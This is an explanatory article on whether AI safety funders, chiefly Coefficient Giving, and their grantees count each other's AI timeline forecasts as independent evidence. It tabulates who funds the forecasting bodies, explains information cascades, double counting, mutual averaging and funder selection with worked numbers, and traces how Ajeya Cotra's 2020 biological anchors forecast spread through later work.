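# Do AI Safety Funders and Grantees Confirm Each Other's AI Timelines?

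## Who pays for forecasts of AI's arrival, and what is the suspected loop?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters usually give either a median year, with earlier and later arrival considered equally likely, or a probability of arrival by a certain date. Timelines matter in AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, because they affect how fast to spend money and what to spend it on. A research programme that will take fifteen years to produce results looks like a poor choice to someone who expects to have only five. Philanthropic foundations fund much of this field. Some of them have written timelines or paid others to produce them, and groups that depend on their grants tell donors and the public that time is short. This raises the suspicion that funders and grantees each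 treat the other's worry as confirmation, and so count the same evidence several times.

In a hypothetical example of the suspected loop, a researcher at a foundation publishes a report that gives even odds of world-changing AI by 2040. A charity that trains young safety researchers then overstates this in its next funding appeal, writing that leading forecasters expect such AI by 2040 and that it must double its intake now. A programme officer at the foundation reads this appeal and a dozen like it, and concludes that well-informed people across the field are worried. Partly because of that impression, the foundation moves its median to 2036 when it next revises its estimate, although nobody involved has learned anything new about AI. The charity then quotes 2036 in its next appeal.

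The story is fiction, but its first step has a real counterpart. In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated when the most consequential kind of AI would become affordable to train. It is much harder to establish whether the later steps have real counterparts, and no study seems to have measured the whole loop.

The suspected loop needs two links. Grantees must cite forecasts that their funder made or paid for, and the funder must count its grantees' urgency as evidence that time is short. With only the first link, a forecast spreads and outsiders may overestimate how many people reached it independently, but the funder's view still rests on its own evidence. With only the second, the funder is listening to people who work on AI every day and may know something it doesn't, which seems like good practice.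 Even when both links exist, a programme officer can stop the process if she recognises her own foundation's number in a grantee's appeal and gives it no weight. Economists' theory of information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, explains when this kind of agreement stops carrying information.

The loop can also run through more than one funder. Suppose a second funder reads the charity's appeal, shortens its own timeline and announces the change, and the first funder takes this as an outside opinion. The first funder's own estimate has then come back to it, but is harder to recognise because another funder announced it.

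Funders' and grantees' timelines could also converge because AI has been improving quickly and everybody can see it. If a new model does in an afternoon what last year's model could not do at all, a foundation and its grantees will both shorten their timelines at about the same time, even if neither copies the other. This common cause and the loop would look the same on a simple plot of who expects what and when, with expected dates moving closer and opinions drawing together, but they differ in whose timelines should change and when. If capabilities drive the change, people whom no safety funder pays should shorten their timelines by comparable amounts, and they should do so after notable models and test results. If the loop drives it, the changes should follow the publication of forecasts, be strongest among the people the funders pay, and carry traces of their source, such as the same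 median year or phrasing. Both could be at work, and the question is then how much confidence the loop adds beyond what the evidence about AI would justify by itself.

### What the dates refer to

Two people who both give the year 2032 may be forecasting different things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but forecasters disagree on how much work counts as most, whether one system must do all of it, and how well it must perform. Several forecasts that funders made themselves are instead about transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. AI could match people at most desk work a decade before it transforms the economy, or a collection of narrower systems could transform the economy without any of them being general. A grantee who cites a forecast of transformative AI as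 a date for AGI is therefore changing the funder's claim. The change also makes it harder for the funder to recognise the claim later.

The time horizon, a measure that the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Why donate?*, an appeal to prospective donors, reports that this length doubled about every seven months over six years, and calls the research "now central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts". The measure is not itself a forecast, so getting a date from it requires extrapolation. Forty hours is a little over five doublings from one hour, so at the seven-month pace models would go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working week in about three years. If the doubling time were half as long, the wait would be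 about a year and a half. Whoever chooses which stretch of the curve to extend therefore has a good deal of influence over the date. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the trend appeared to be speeding up, and added in a footnote that METR was struggling to continue the measurement because models had begun to saturate its tasks.

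### The largest funder

Suspicion falls mainly on Coefficient Giving because of its size. The organisation, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants across many causes, from malaria vaccines to farm animal welfare. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists were interested in it.

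*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a late-summer 2026 post by Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking, gives the funder's current totals. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and new organisations into the field), and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It gave a little over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, so its AI safety funding alone is on course to match that total in 2026.

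Berger's March 2026 letter gives much smaller figures of $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. These cover only the technical AI safety team and leave out security and fieldbuilding grants, so they do not conflict with the broader figures. The narrower figure more than tripled while the broader one slightly more than doubled, so quoting the faster growth with the larger total would be misleading. Berger also wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but the plan changed within six months.

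The larger the share of a field that one funder pays for, the more of the informed people whose worry it might take as a sign are its own grantees. The late-summer post describes with pride how Coefficient Giving's grantmakers encouraged some grantees to bring bigger plans, and names Redwood Research, a technical safety lab (more than $70 million over two years), and the research institute Epoch AI ($68 million over three). Encouraging a good grantee to grow is ordinary philanthropy, but it means that a larger request with a more pressing case may partly be a response to the funder's prompting. A funder that wanted to gauge how alarmed its grantees were would have to account for that prompting first.

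### Who pays the forecasters

Eight organizations supply much of the material for arguments about AI timelines by producing forecasts or measurements, or by publicizing forecasts. Their disclosures and the funders' grant records show who pays for most of them.

Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, is the most open about its funding. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* described Epoch AI, then a new grantee, as an organisation that investigates trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The nine entries from Coefficient Giving total $47.8 million, about 96 per cent of the value of all donations with a stated amount. The newest, $22.7 million in October 2026, is almost exactly a third of the $68 million renewal, so it is probably the first year's instalment.

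Open Philanthropy has also funded three bodies that gather other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute studies the forecasts of experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Its largest recorded grant is Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. Open Philanthropy also paid for a panel of AI experts who forecast capabilities, adoption and economic effects, and had earlier made two grants for the science of forecasting. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probability estimates, has received five grants listed by Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts surveys machine-learning researchers about when they expect various milestones. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to it, including one for the survey itself, Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Longterm Wiki's grant database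 entry *General Support of AI Impacts* records a further $341,000 in 2023 from the Future of Life Institute and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but the entry is flagged as needing attention.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, mainly passes forecasts on, through articles and podcasts on AI for people choosing what to work on. The charity's *Our donors* sorts its backers into brackets, and Coefficient Giving is alone in the top one. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters known for its results in forecasting competitions, has no traceable funder.

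The AI Futures Project and METR get their money from other sources. The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its website gives its main sources as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, and one major individual donor, whom it does not name. A September 2025 update to its public appeal for donations, Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, lists $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the fund's contribution as $2,035,000. The difference is $95,000 that the fund had granted in advance and $500,000 that it would pay only to match other people's gifts. METR announced its first large-scale support in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The Audacious Project is a funding initiative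 housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's website now names more than a dozen supporters, without amounts. Coefficient Giving is not among them, though the list is open-ended.

| Body | Funder | Amount | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million in nine grants | 2022–2026 | Epoch AI |
| Epoch AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 in two grants | 2026 | Epoch AI |
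| Epoch AI | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| METR | The Audacious Project | Not confirmed | Announced 2024 | METR |
| METR | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $548,000, of which $428,000 to match other gifts | 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| METR | Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, Schmidt Sciences and others | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | METR |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Coefficient Giving | $10,080,000, general support | Not confirmed | Open Philanthropy |
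| Forecasting Research Institute | Coefficient Giving | $6,305,675 over three years, science of forecasting | By June 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Coefficient Giving | $1,071,000 over two years, panel of AI experts | Not confirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | Coefficient Giving | $11.9 million in five grants | 2022, 2023, 2024; two not confirmed | Open Philanthropy |
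| Metaculus | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $750,000 | 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| AI Impacts | Coefficient Giving | $1.5 million in six grants | 2016–2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Impacts | Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn | $341,000, not confirmed | 2023 | Longterm Wiki |
| AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,035,000, of which $500,000 to match other gifts | 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
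| AI Futures Project | Private donors, not named | $3.05 million | By September 2025 | Manifund |
| 80,000 Hours | Coefficient Giving | Over £20 million | 2017–2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| 80,000 Hours | Jaan Tallinn | £100,000 to £400,000 | Up to 2024 | 80,000 Hours |
| Samotsvety | None found | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | None |

Coefficient Giving has funded five of the eight, including those a careful outsider would consult to check a timeline: Epoch AI for trends, the Forecasting Research Institute for expert panels, Metaculus for crowd forecasts, and AI Impacts for surveys of researchers. If the foundation checked its own timeline against these four and found that they gave similar answers, it would be relying on sources it had funded itself.

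That does not make the forecasts wrong. A grant for a survey pays for the questions to be asked, but the answers come from researchers who mostly have no connection with the foundation. Epoch AI requires full editorial independence in its partnerships. It also has competing financial incentives, since it does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies and holds some AI and semiconductor stocks. Funders have more room to influence which questions forecasters ask, which forecasting organizations survive, and how widely their results spread. For example, Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)*, a database copy of the grant record, lists $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy to the careers charity for marketing and advertising alone.

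Open Philanthropy openly wanted its grantees to use the forecasts it paid for. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, the record of a $5.5 million grant from May 2022, states the hope that better forecasting tools will help "Open Philanthropy, our grantees, and many others" to plan. Open Philanthropy separately hired Metaculus, under a $100,000 contract, to work on forecasting the future of machine learning. Grantees' use of funded forecasts is the first link in the suspected loop, and here the funder intended it. That is sensible, since forecasts are worth paying for only if people use them. Harm would come only if the funder later heard those forecasts from its grantees and treated them as new information.

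The Survival and Flourishing Fund reaches its decisions differently. In its 2025 round, which recommended $34.3 million, twelve evaluators each stated how valuable further money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn then set a number for how far he wished to defer to each evaluator. Some of the evaluators are also grantees in a sense. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for two decades. The institute received a recommendation of $1.6 million in the same round, nearly all of it from a panel on which neither man sat. The evaluators were judging applications rather than dates, but someone who believes that AGI is a few years off will presumably value an applicant like the AI Futures Project more highly than someone who does not, so the field's own sense of urgency can directly influence the fund's grants.

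METR and the AI Futures Project are then the two best candidates for evidence that reaches Coefficient Giving from outside its own grants, though how independent they are is uncertain. Both take money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so any agreement between them would not be agreement between separately funded groups. In 2025 METR engaged Epoch AI to build a software engineering benchmark. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report, left Coefficient Giving in 2025 and is now on METR's technical staff. The seven-month result predates her move, but anyone comparing a future METR forecast with one from Coefficient Giving will have to ask whether she worked on both.

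## How can one forecast, repeated, look like many?

A reader who sees the same date in a foundation's report, a charity's appeal and a forecaster's blog may have found three pieces of evidence or only one. She may misjudge this through her own mistake, but other people's choices can also mislead her, even when everyone reasons well. Research in economics, statistics and the philosophy of science offers at least four explanations. People may follow the choices of those before them, count one source several times, average their opinions with one another, or hear only from forecasters a funder has chosen to support.

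### Following those who went before

Each person in an information cascade may be right to ignore their own evidence. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gave the example of a hundred diners choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each diner also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A arrives first and goes there. The second diner works out what the first one's tip must have been. It cancels her own tip for B, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have done that whatever her tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All hundred end up in A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner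 had followed her own tip, the third would have gone to B and so would everyone after him.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often such a crowd goes wrong in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Their model can be adapted to AI timelines. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. People speak one after another, each announcing "soon" or "not soon". Each person has a private signal that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier announcements but not the reasons for them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own signal.

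The first speaker announces his signal. The second speaker announces hers too, because if it disagrees with his, the two cancel out and she goes with her own. Listeners can therefore infer both signals. If the first two announcements differ, they cancel and the third speaker is in the position of the first. If they agree, the third speaker joins them whatever her own signal, because it is outnumbered if it disagrees. From then on, announcements add no information. This cascade starts as soon as one side leads by two.

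The result therefore depends on the first pair of speakers who agree. Both speakers in a pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. The crowd therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, and it settles after 3.6 speakers on average. If a hundred people had instead written down their signals without hearing each other, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

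The error rate depends on what people do at a tie. Bikhchandani and colleagues had them toss a coin, which raises the share of wrong cascades from one in five to two in seven for the same signals. A second speaker whose signal disagrees with the first speaker may then agree with him because of the toss, and the third speaker cannot distinguish this from real agreement.

Cascades are also fragile. The choices of two thousand people in a cascade reveal no more evidence than the choices of the two who started it, so one public signal about as good as a single person's private one can make people use their own evidence again. Assuming signals that are right three times in four, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that 81% of cascades were correct when no public information arrived. The figure rose to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. AI companies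 publish new models and test results all the time, so a mistaken cascade about timelines should not last long if the news clearly contradicts it.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in the laboratory in the 1990s. They used two urns, one with two balls marked A and one marked B, and the other with the reverse, so a random draw indicated the correct urn two times in three. Subjects, who did not know which urn was in use, took turns drawing a ball in private and announcing their guess to the others, and they earned money for a correct answer. Cascades formed regularly. Sometimes the early draws were unrepresentative, and later subjects kept announcing the wrong urn even though the later draws indicated the right one. The sequences were too short to show much about how long such an error lasts. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment, added a version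 that rewarded people for conforming to one another's reports, and also observed substantial cascades. The added version is closer to the position of a grantee who suspects that the funder likes to hear agreement.

The theory depends on people seeing only each other's coarse choices, such as "soon" or "not soon". Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by the economist In Ho Lee that when choices are continuous, behaviour generally converges on the right answer, because even a small adjustment reveals something about a person's evidence. A median year is a nearly continuous choice, and forecasters often publish their reasoning as well. A cascade is therefore more likely to explain a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat AI as an urgent cause at all, than a gradual movement in published medians.

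### Counting one source several times

People in a cascade who understand their situation are not overconfident. In the example above, an onlooker who knows how the cascade formed is 80% sure that the crowd is right, and crowds like it are right 80% of the time. The economists Eyster and Rabin make this point about rational herding in general, noting that people who herd with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. If people are often confident in false beliefs, they must be making a mistake, and double counting is the obvious candidate.

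Suppose a reader puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then reads a foundation's report whose evidence is strong enough to double those odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. Five of the foundation's grantees repeat the conclusion, and she counts each repetition as new evidence of the same strength. Her odds double each time, so her estimate climbs from 33% to 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and finally 94%. If the grantees added no evidence of their own, her estimate should still be 33%.

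Double counting exaggerates the original source's conclusion, whether that source favours short or long timelines. If the report had halved the reader's odds, bringing the probability to 11%, the same five repetitions would have lowered it to 0.4%. A loop of this kind could have kept the field just as convinced of long timelines.

Grantees usually add something, so the real case lies between one source and six. Statisticians have a formula for the effective number of independent sources. Take *n* forecasters whose errors are typically the same size, and let *r* be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. At *r* = 0 one forecaster's error gives no hint of another's, and at *r* = 1 they all make the same error. Averaging the forecasts reduces the variance, the usual measure of how far estimates scatter, to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* of what it is for one forecaster. Independent forecasters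 would reduce it to 1/*n*. The group is therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. Six forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2. Recruiting more of them barely helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number is worth only 1.25, which is less than two forecasters with independent errors. If the reader above had treated the six documents as 1.2 reports, she would have arrived at about 36% instead of 94%.

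The formula concerns errors, and people can agree without sharing errors. Two people reading separate, accurate thermometers will agree because both are right. Measuring *r* would require many forecasts with known outcomes, which nobody has for the arrival of AGI. Anyone who applies the formula to timelines therefore has to guess *r* from who made each forecast, who paid for it, and what earlier work it relies on.

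People neglect correlation even when they know how it arose. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked students in Bonn to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. In one round the true number was 10 and the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group of students saw these four numbers. For the other group, the experimenters averaged each of the last three with A's 12, so these students saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the numbers were produced, had passed a quiz on it, and could have recovered the original estimates with simple arithmetic. Averaging the four numbers they saw gives 9.88, because A's estimate counts more than the others. The median answer was 8 in the group with independent numbers and 9.1 in the group with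 correlated ones.

The same thing happened in nine of the ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann scored each student from 0 (full correction for the repetition) to 1 (no correction). The median was 0.68 with correlated numbers and 0.05 with independent ones. Most students corrected either fully or hardly at all. The error cost students in the correlated group about €2.70 each, almost half of what students earned on average from their answers. When the payments were tripled, students spent longer on the task, but the median was still 0.65.

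The median student no longer showed the bias when there were only two computers and one averaged message. When Enke and Zimmermann kept two computers but sent more messages based on them, some neglect returned, although the arithmetic was no harder. When they gave the same students both versions of the task, which drew attention to the overlap, the vast majority answered correctly. The main difficulty was noticing the repetition. A programme officer reading grant applications has a harder job than these students because she has no diagram showing who has read whom. But she does have years of experience with the applicants, and the students had no comparable experience.

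This evidence supports only part of the 94% example. Students who neglected the correlation averaged the messages, so their estimates stayed between the lowest and highest message. The reader in the example makes a more damaging mistake, treating each repetition as a reason to move the estimate further. The experiment did not test for that mistake.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were updating on one another's AI timelines as if they were independent, when most of what anyone knew about timelines came from perhaps the same ten people. He launched a survey to find out whom people actually deferred to, and he advised anyone who gives a median timeline to also explain whose view it rests on. One commenter, Emrik, pointed out a problem that such disclosure would not fix. A listener who hears technical reasons for a short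 timeline may believe she is weighing the reasons when she is mostly trusting the speaker, and she would then sincerely report an independent view.

### Averaging with each other

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model in which people repeatedly replace their estimates with a weighted average of their own and other people's. Suppose a funder expects AGI in 30 years and a grantee expects it in 10, and each round, both move a quarter of the way towards the other's estimate. After one round they are at 25 and 15, after two at 22.5 and 17.5, and after three at 21.25 and 18.75. Each round halves the gap, which shrinks from 20 years to 2.5, and both estimates approach 20.

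By the last round the two organisations agree closely, but they have learned only each other's opinions and nothing new about AI. Someone who saw only that round might mistake their agreement for confirmation. The funder is also partly agreeing with itself. In the second round it moves towards the grantee's 15, which already gives a quarter of its weight to the funder's original 30. One sixteenth of the weight in the funder's new estimate therefore comes from its own original estimate, through the grantee.

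The more stubborn side pulls the meeting point towards its own forecast. If the funder still moves a quarter of the way each round but the grantee moves only a twentieth, they end up at 13.3 years instead of 20. Stubborn grantees can thus pull a funder a long way towards short timelines. With no other influence, though, they cannot pull the funder below their own starting forecast of 10 years, because an average stays within the range of its inputs. Mutual averaging alone therefore cannot explain a drift to ever shorter dates, although it can explain why a field converges.

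News about AI could keep shortening both parties' timelines, and so could a small, regular exaggeration. Suppose both have settled at 20 years, but the grantee's funding appeals always give a date two years earlier than the grantee believes. In each round, the funder moves a quarter of the way towards the appeal, and the grantee moves a quarter of the way towards the funder. The average of their estimates falls by a quarter of a year per round for as long as the habit lasts. After forty rounds it reaches 10 years, the estimate that only the grantee held before the two settled at 20. The drift stops if the funder knows about the habit and adds the two years back.

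Double counting produces a faster drift. Suppose a foundation's own research moves it from 20% to 33% on AGI within ten years, and a grantee adopts the 33%. If the two average their numbers, both stay at 33%. But if the foundation treats the grantee's 33% as a new finding as strong as its own research, it doubles its odds again and goes to 50%. The grantee then quotes 50%, and the next round takes the foundation to 67%. Averaging in a grantee's similar number does little harm, but counting that number as further evidence can keep pushing the foundation's estimate toward 100%.

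### Choosing whom to hear

A funder can also change the apparent consensus without changing anybody's mind. Suppose ten honest forecasters expect AGI in 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years, with a mean of 27.5 years. A funder supports the four with the shortest timelines, perhaps because they have the most urgent plans. Those four now have staff, reports and conference talks, while the other six return to other jobs. Anyone who then asks the people working full time on the question will hear a mean forecast of 12.5 years, which is 15 years shorter than the mean of the original ten.

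The philosophers of science Holman and Bruner studied the equivalent in medical research in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Using the history of medicine and a formal model, they argued that industry funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual in it, as long as researchers use different methods and the system rewards merit. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), a company looks for scientists whose methods already tend to give the answers it likes and pays them to continue. The money lets them publish more, run larger studies and train more students, who then produce similar results. In one of Holman and Bruner's cases, involving a class of heart drugs, industry funded researchers who tested whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and passed over those who tested whether patients lived longer.

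Surveying the whole field would not undo the bias, because funded forecasters also train students. If each of the four funded forecasters trains two people who share that forecaster's view, the field grows from ten to eighteen. The mean forecast then falls from 27.5 to about 20.8 years, even if the survey gives the six unfunded forecasters equal weight.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) extends the argument to technology companies. It cites evidence that tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and that reviewers funded by the soda industry were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. Selection could explain these patterns, but so could researchers bending their conclusions to please a sponsor.

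Unlike a tobacco company, a philanthropic funder has no product to protect, and it may have good reasons for its choices. If the four forecasters with the shortest timelines are also the four best, then 12.5 years is the better estimate, and the funder has improved the debate. But as with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, a sincere belief that AGI is near may be enough for the mechanism to work, even without bad motives.

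Some of the selection happens before any funder is involved. In the discussion of Clarke's post, Emrik compared AI safety with the philosophy of religion. About 70% of specialists in that field accept or lean towards theism, against 16% of all respondents to a large survey of philosophers. People who believe in God are more likely to take up the subject, and people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on AI safety, so short timelines among grantees are not surprising by themselves.

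Holman and Bruner concluded that adding a second, independent funder makes the bias worse unless the funding comes with further restrictions. This is probably because a funder who goes by track record will favour researchers whose records the first funder's money helped to build. In AI safety, a new donor looking for productive organisations would find many that had grown with Coefficient Giving's money.

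Selection becomes a feedback loop when the funder updates on the views of the people it selected. Suppose a funder starts with a forecast of 27.5 years, the mean of all ten forecasters, and supports the four with the shortest timelines. Each year it moves its forecast a quarter of the way towards their mean of 12.5. Its forecast falls to 23.75 after one year and just under 21 after two. None of the grantees has read the funder's forecast or changed an opinion, so a search for copied numbers would find nothing.

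### Telling the mechanisms apart

Most of these mechanisms work with influence in one direction only, and each should leave different traces in dated documents.

| Mechanism | Influence it needs | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | One way, from earlier people to later ones | Latecomers give other people's agreement as their reason; modest public news can reverse the whole group |
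| Double counting | One way to mislead an outsider; both ways for a funder to be swayed by its own forecast | Several documents lead back to one source; confidence rises when there is no new evidence |
| Mutual averaging | Both ways for the parties to meet in the middle | The gap closes from both sides, so grantees with short timelines lengthen them |
| Selection by funding | One way, money from funder to grantee | Grantees already had short timelines before the grant; the funded group's average changes although individuals do not |

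Suppose a funder has a 30-year timeline and its grantees have 10-year timelines. A real jump in AI capability should shorten both, whereas mutual averaging should shorten the funder's and lengthen the grantees'. If the grantees' timelines never move towards 30 years, then at most the funder is averaging. Selection is harder to detect, because comparing average timelines before and after a round of grants can't distinguish it from persuasion. Separating the two requires forecasts that named people made before they applied, preferably including applicants the funder rejected.

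## How far did one funder's 2020 forecast spread?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is a good one to trace from a funder into the wider field because it has a date, an author with a known employer, and many later readers who mentioned it when giving their own views. Cotra worked on it at Open Philanthropy mainly between May 2019 and July 2020 (Cotra, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, 2022). In September 2020 she posted it on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to share its main graphics on social media, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and might contain errors.

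### From a brain to a date

Computer scientists measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Training an AI model, the process by which it learns, takes far more of them than running it afterwards. Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford them.

Cotra started from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy analyst, that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Scott Alexander explains the middle of that range in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as about one operation. Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than nature, so a model matching the brain would need 10¹⁶ operations per second just to run.

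Nobody knows how much training such a model would need, so Cotra made six guesses, which she called anchors. Three concern a brain-sized neural network and differ in horizon, meaning how long the model must work before it gets feedback on its performance. The other three are based on human childhood, evolution and the genome.

| Anchor | Where the number comes from | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
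|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Human lifetime | 10¹⁵ operations a second for the 10⁹ seconds of growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
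| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome, long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra left the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* explains.

The forecast then uses three trends to convert the number of operations needed into a year. Cotra assumed that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years. She also projected that companies would spend $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and that this spending would double every two years after that, up to about 1% of a country's GDP.

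A simplified calculation shows when training becomes affordable if the medium-horizon anchor is right and training needs 10³³ operations. One dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the training run would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. If the requirement halves every three years, it falls to about 8 × 10³⁰ operations by 2041. By then a dollar buys about 340 times as much computation as in 2020, so the run costs about $230 billion. Spending that doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025 reaches $256 billion in 2041, just enough to cover it. Cotra's full model used a wide range of values for each anchor, and its median was about ten years later.

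Cotra's best guesses were 18% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 (rounded from the model's median of 2052 or 2053) and 80% by 2100. She thought a cautious reader could reasonably put the median at 2090 and an aggressive one at 2040, and that anything from 2% to 45% by 2036 might be defensible. Quoting only "2050" omits this uncertainty.

### Who used it

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarized the forecast for a general audience in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his personal blog, Cold Takes. He called it the forecast he found most informative, though he saw its many assumptions as a weakness. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

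Karnofsky supported those estimates with a table of nine in-depth pieces. In 2022, volunteers reviewed his article as a red-teaming exercise, deliberately looking for faults in its argument. They counted six of the nine pieces as Open Philanthropy's own analyses. Karnofsky had disclosed in a footnote that many of the technical reports came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run. The reviewers found his reading of the reports accurate and his forecast reasonable, but they wanted him to state how much weight he gave each source and to consider more outside work.

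Only three of the nine pieces gave probabilities by year: Cotra's model, a survey of AI researchers, and a second Open Philanthropy report, by Tom Davidson, which estimated the chance of success mainly from how long people had already tried. Cotra and Davidson had the same employer, but his method gave about 20% by 2100, while hers gave 80%. The nine pieces were not all independent of one another, and the funder's analysts did not all give the same answer.

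The reviewers' statistical check is weaker than their reading of the sources. They fitted smooth curves to each report's figures for 2036 and 2100 and used them to estimate the years between. This gave Cotra only about 40% by 2060, although she had estimated 50% by 2050. Karnofsky's 50% by 2060 is above all their fitted curves, probably because the curves are too low in the middle.

Epoch AI, an Open Philanthropy grantee since 2022, also weighted Cotra's work heavily. For its literature review of timelines, Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted five explicit models. They gave Cotra's an average weight of 50% and Davidson's 28%, so more than three quarters of the weight went to the funder's own reports. Staff members disagreed, however, with individual weights on Cotra's model ranging at least from 42% to 83%.

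Epoch AI's weighted average of the five models gave 27% by 2050. Without Cotra's model, the other four at the same relative weights would have given about 11%. Her forecast therefore accounted for most of the average, which makes the average a poor second opinion on it.

Epoch AI's staff also rated five forecasts that rest on people's judgement instead of an explicit model. They gave the most weight, 40%, to Samotsvety's forecast, 17% to Cotra's 2022 update and 12% to Karnofsky's estimate. Cotra derived her update from the same model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the first list, so her work enters the review in three places. The staff explain these connections and keep the two averages separate. But anyone who took the judgements' median of 2045 as confirmation of a 2052 model would have counted some of Cotra's reasoning twice.

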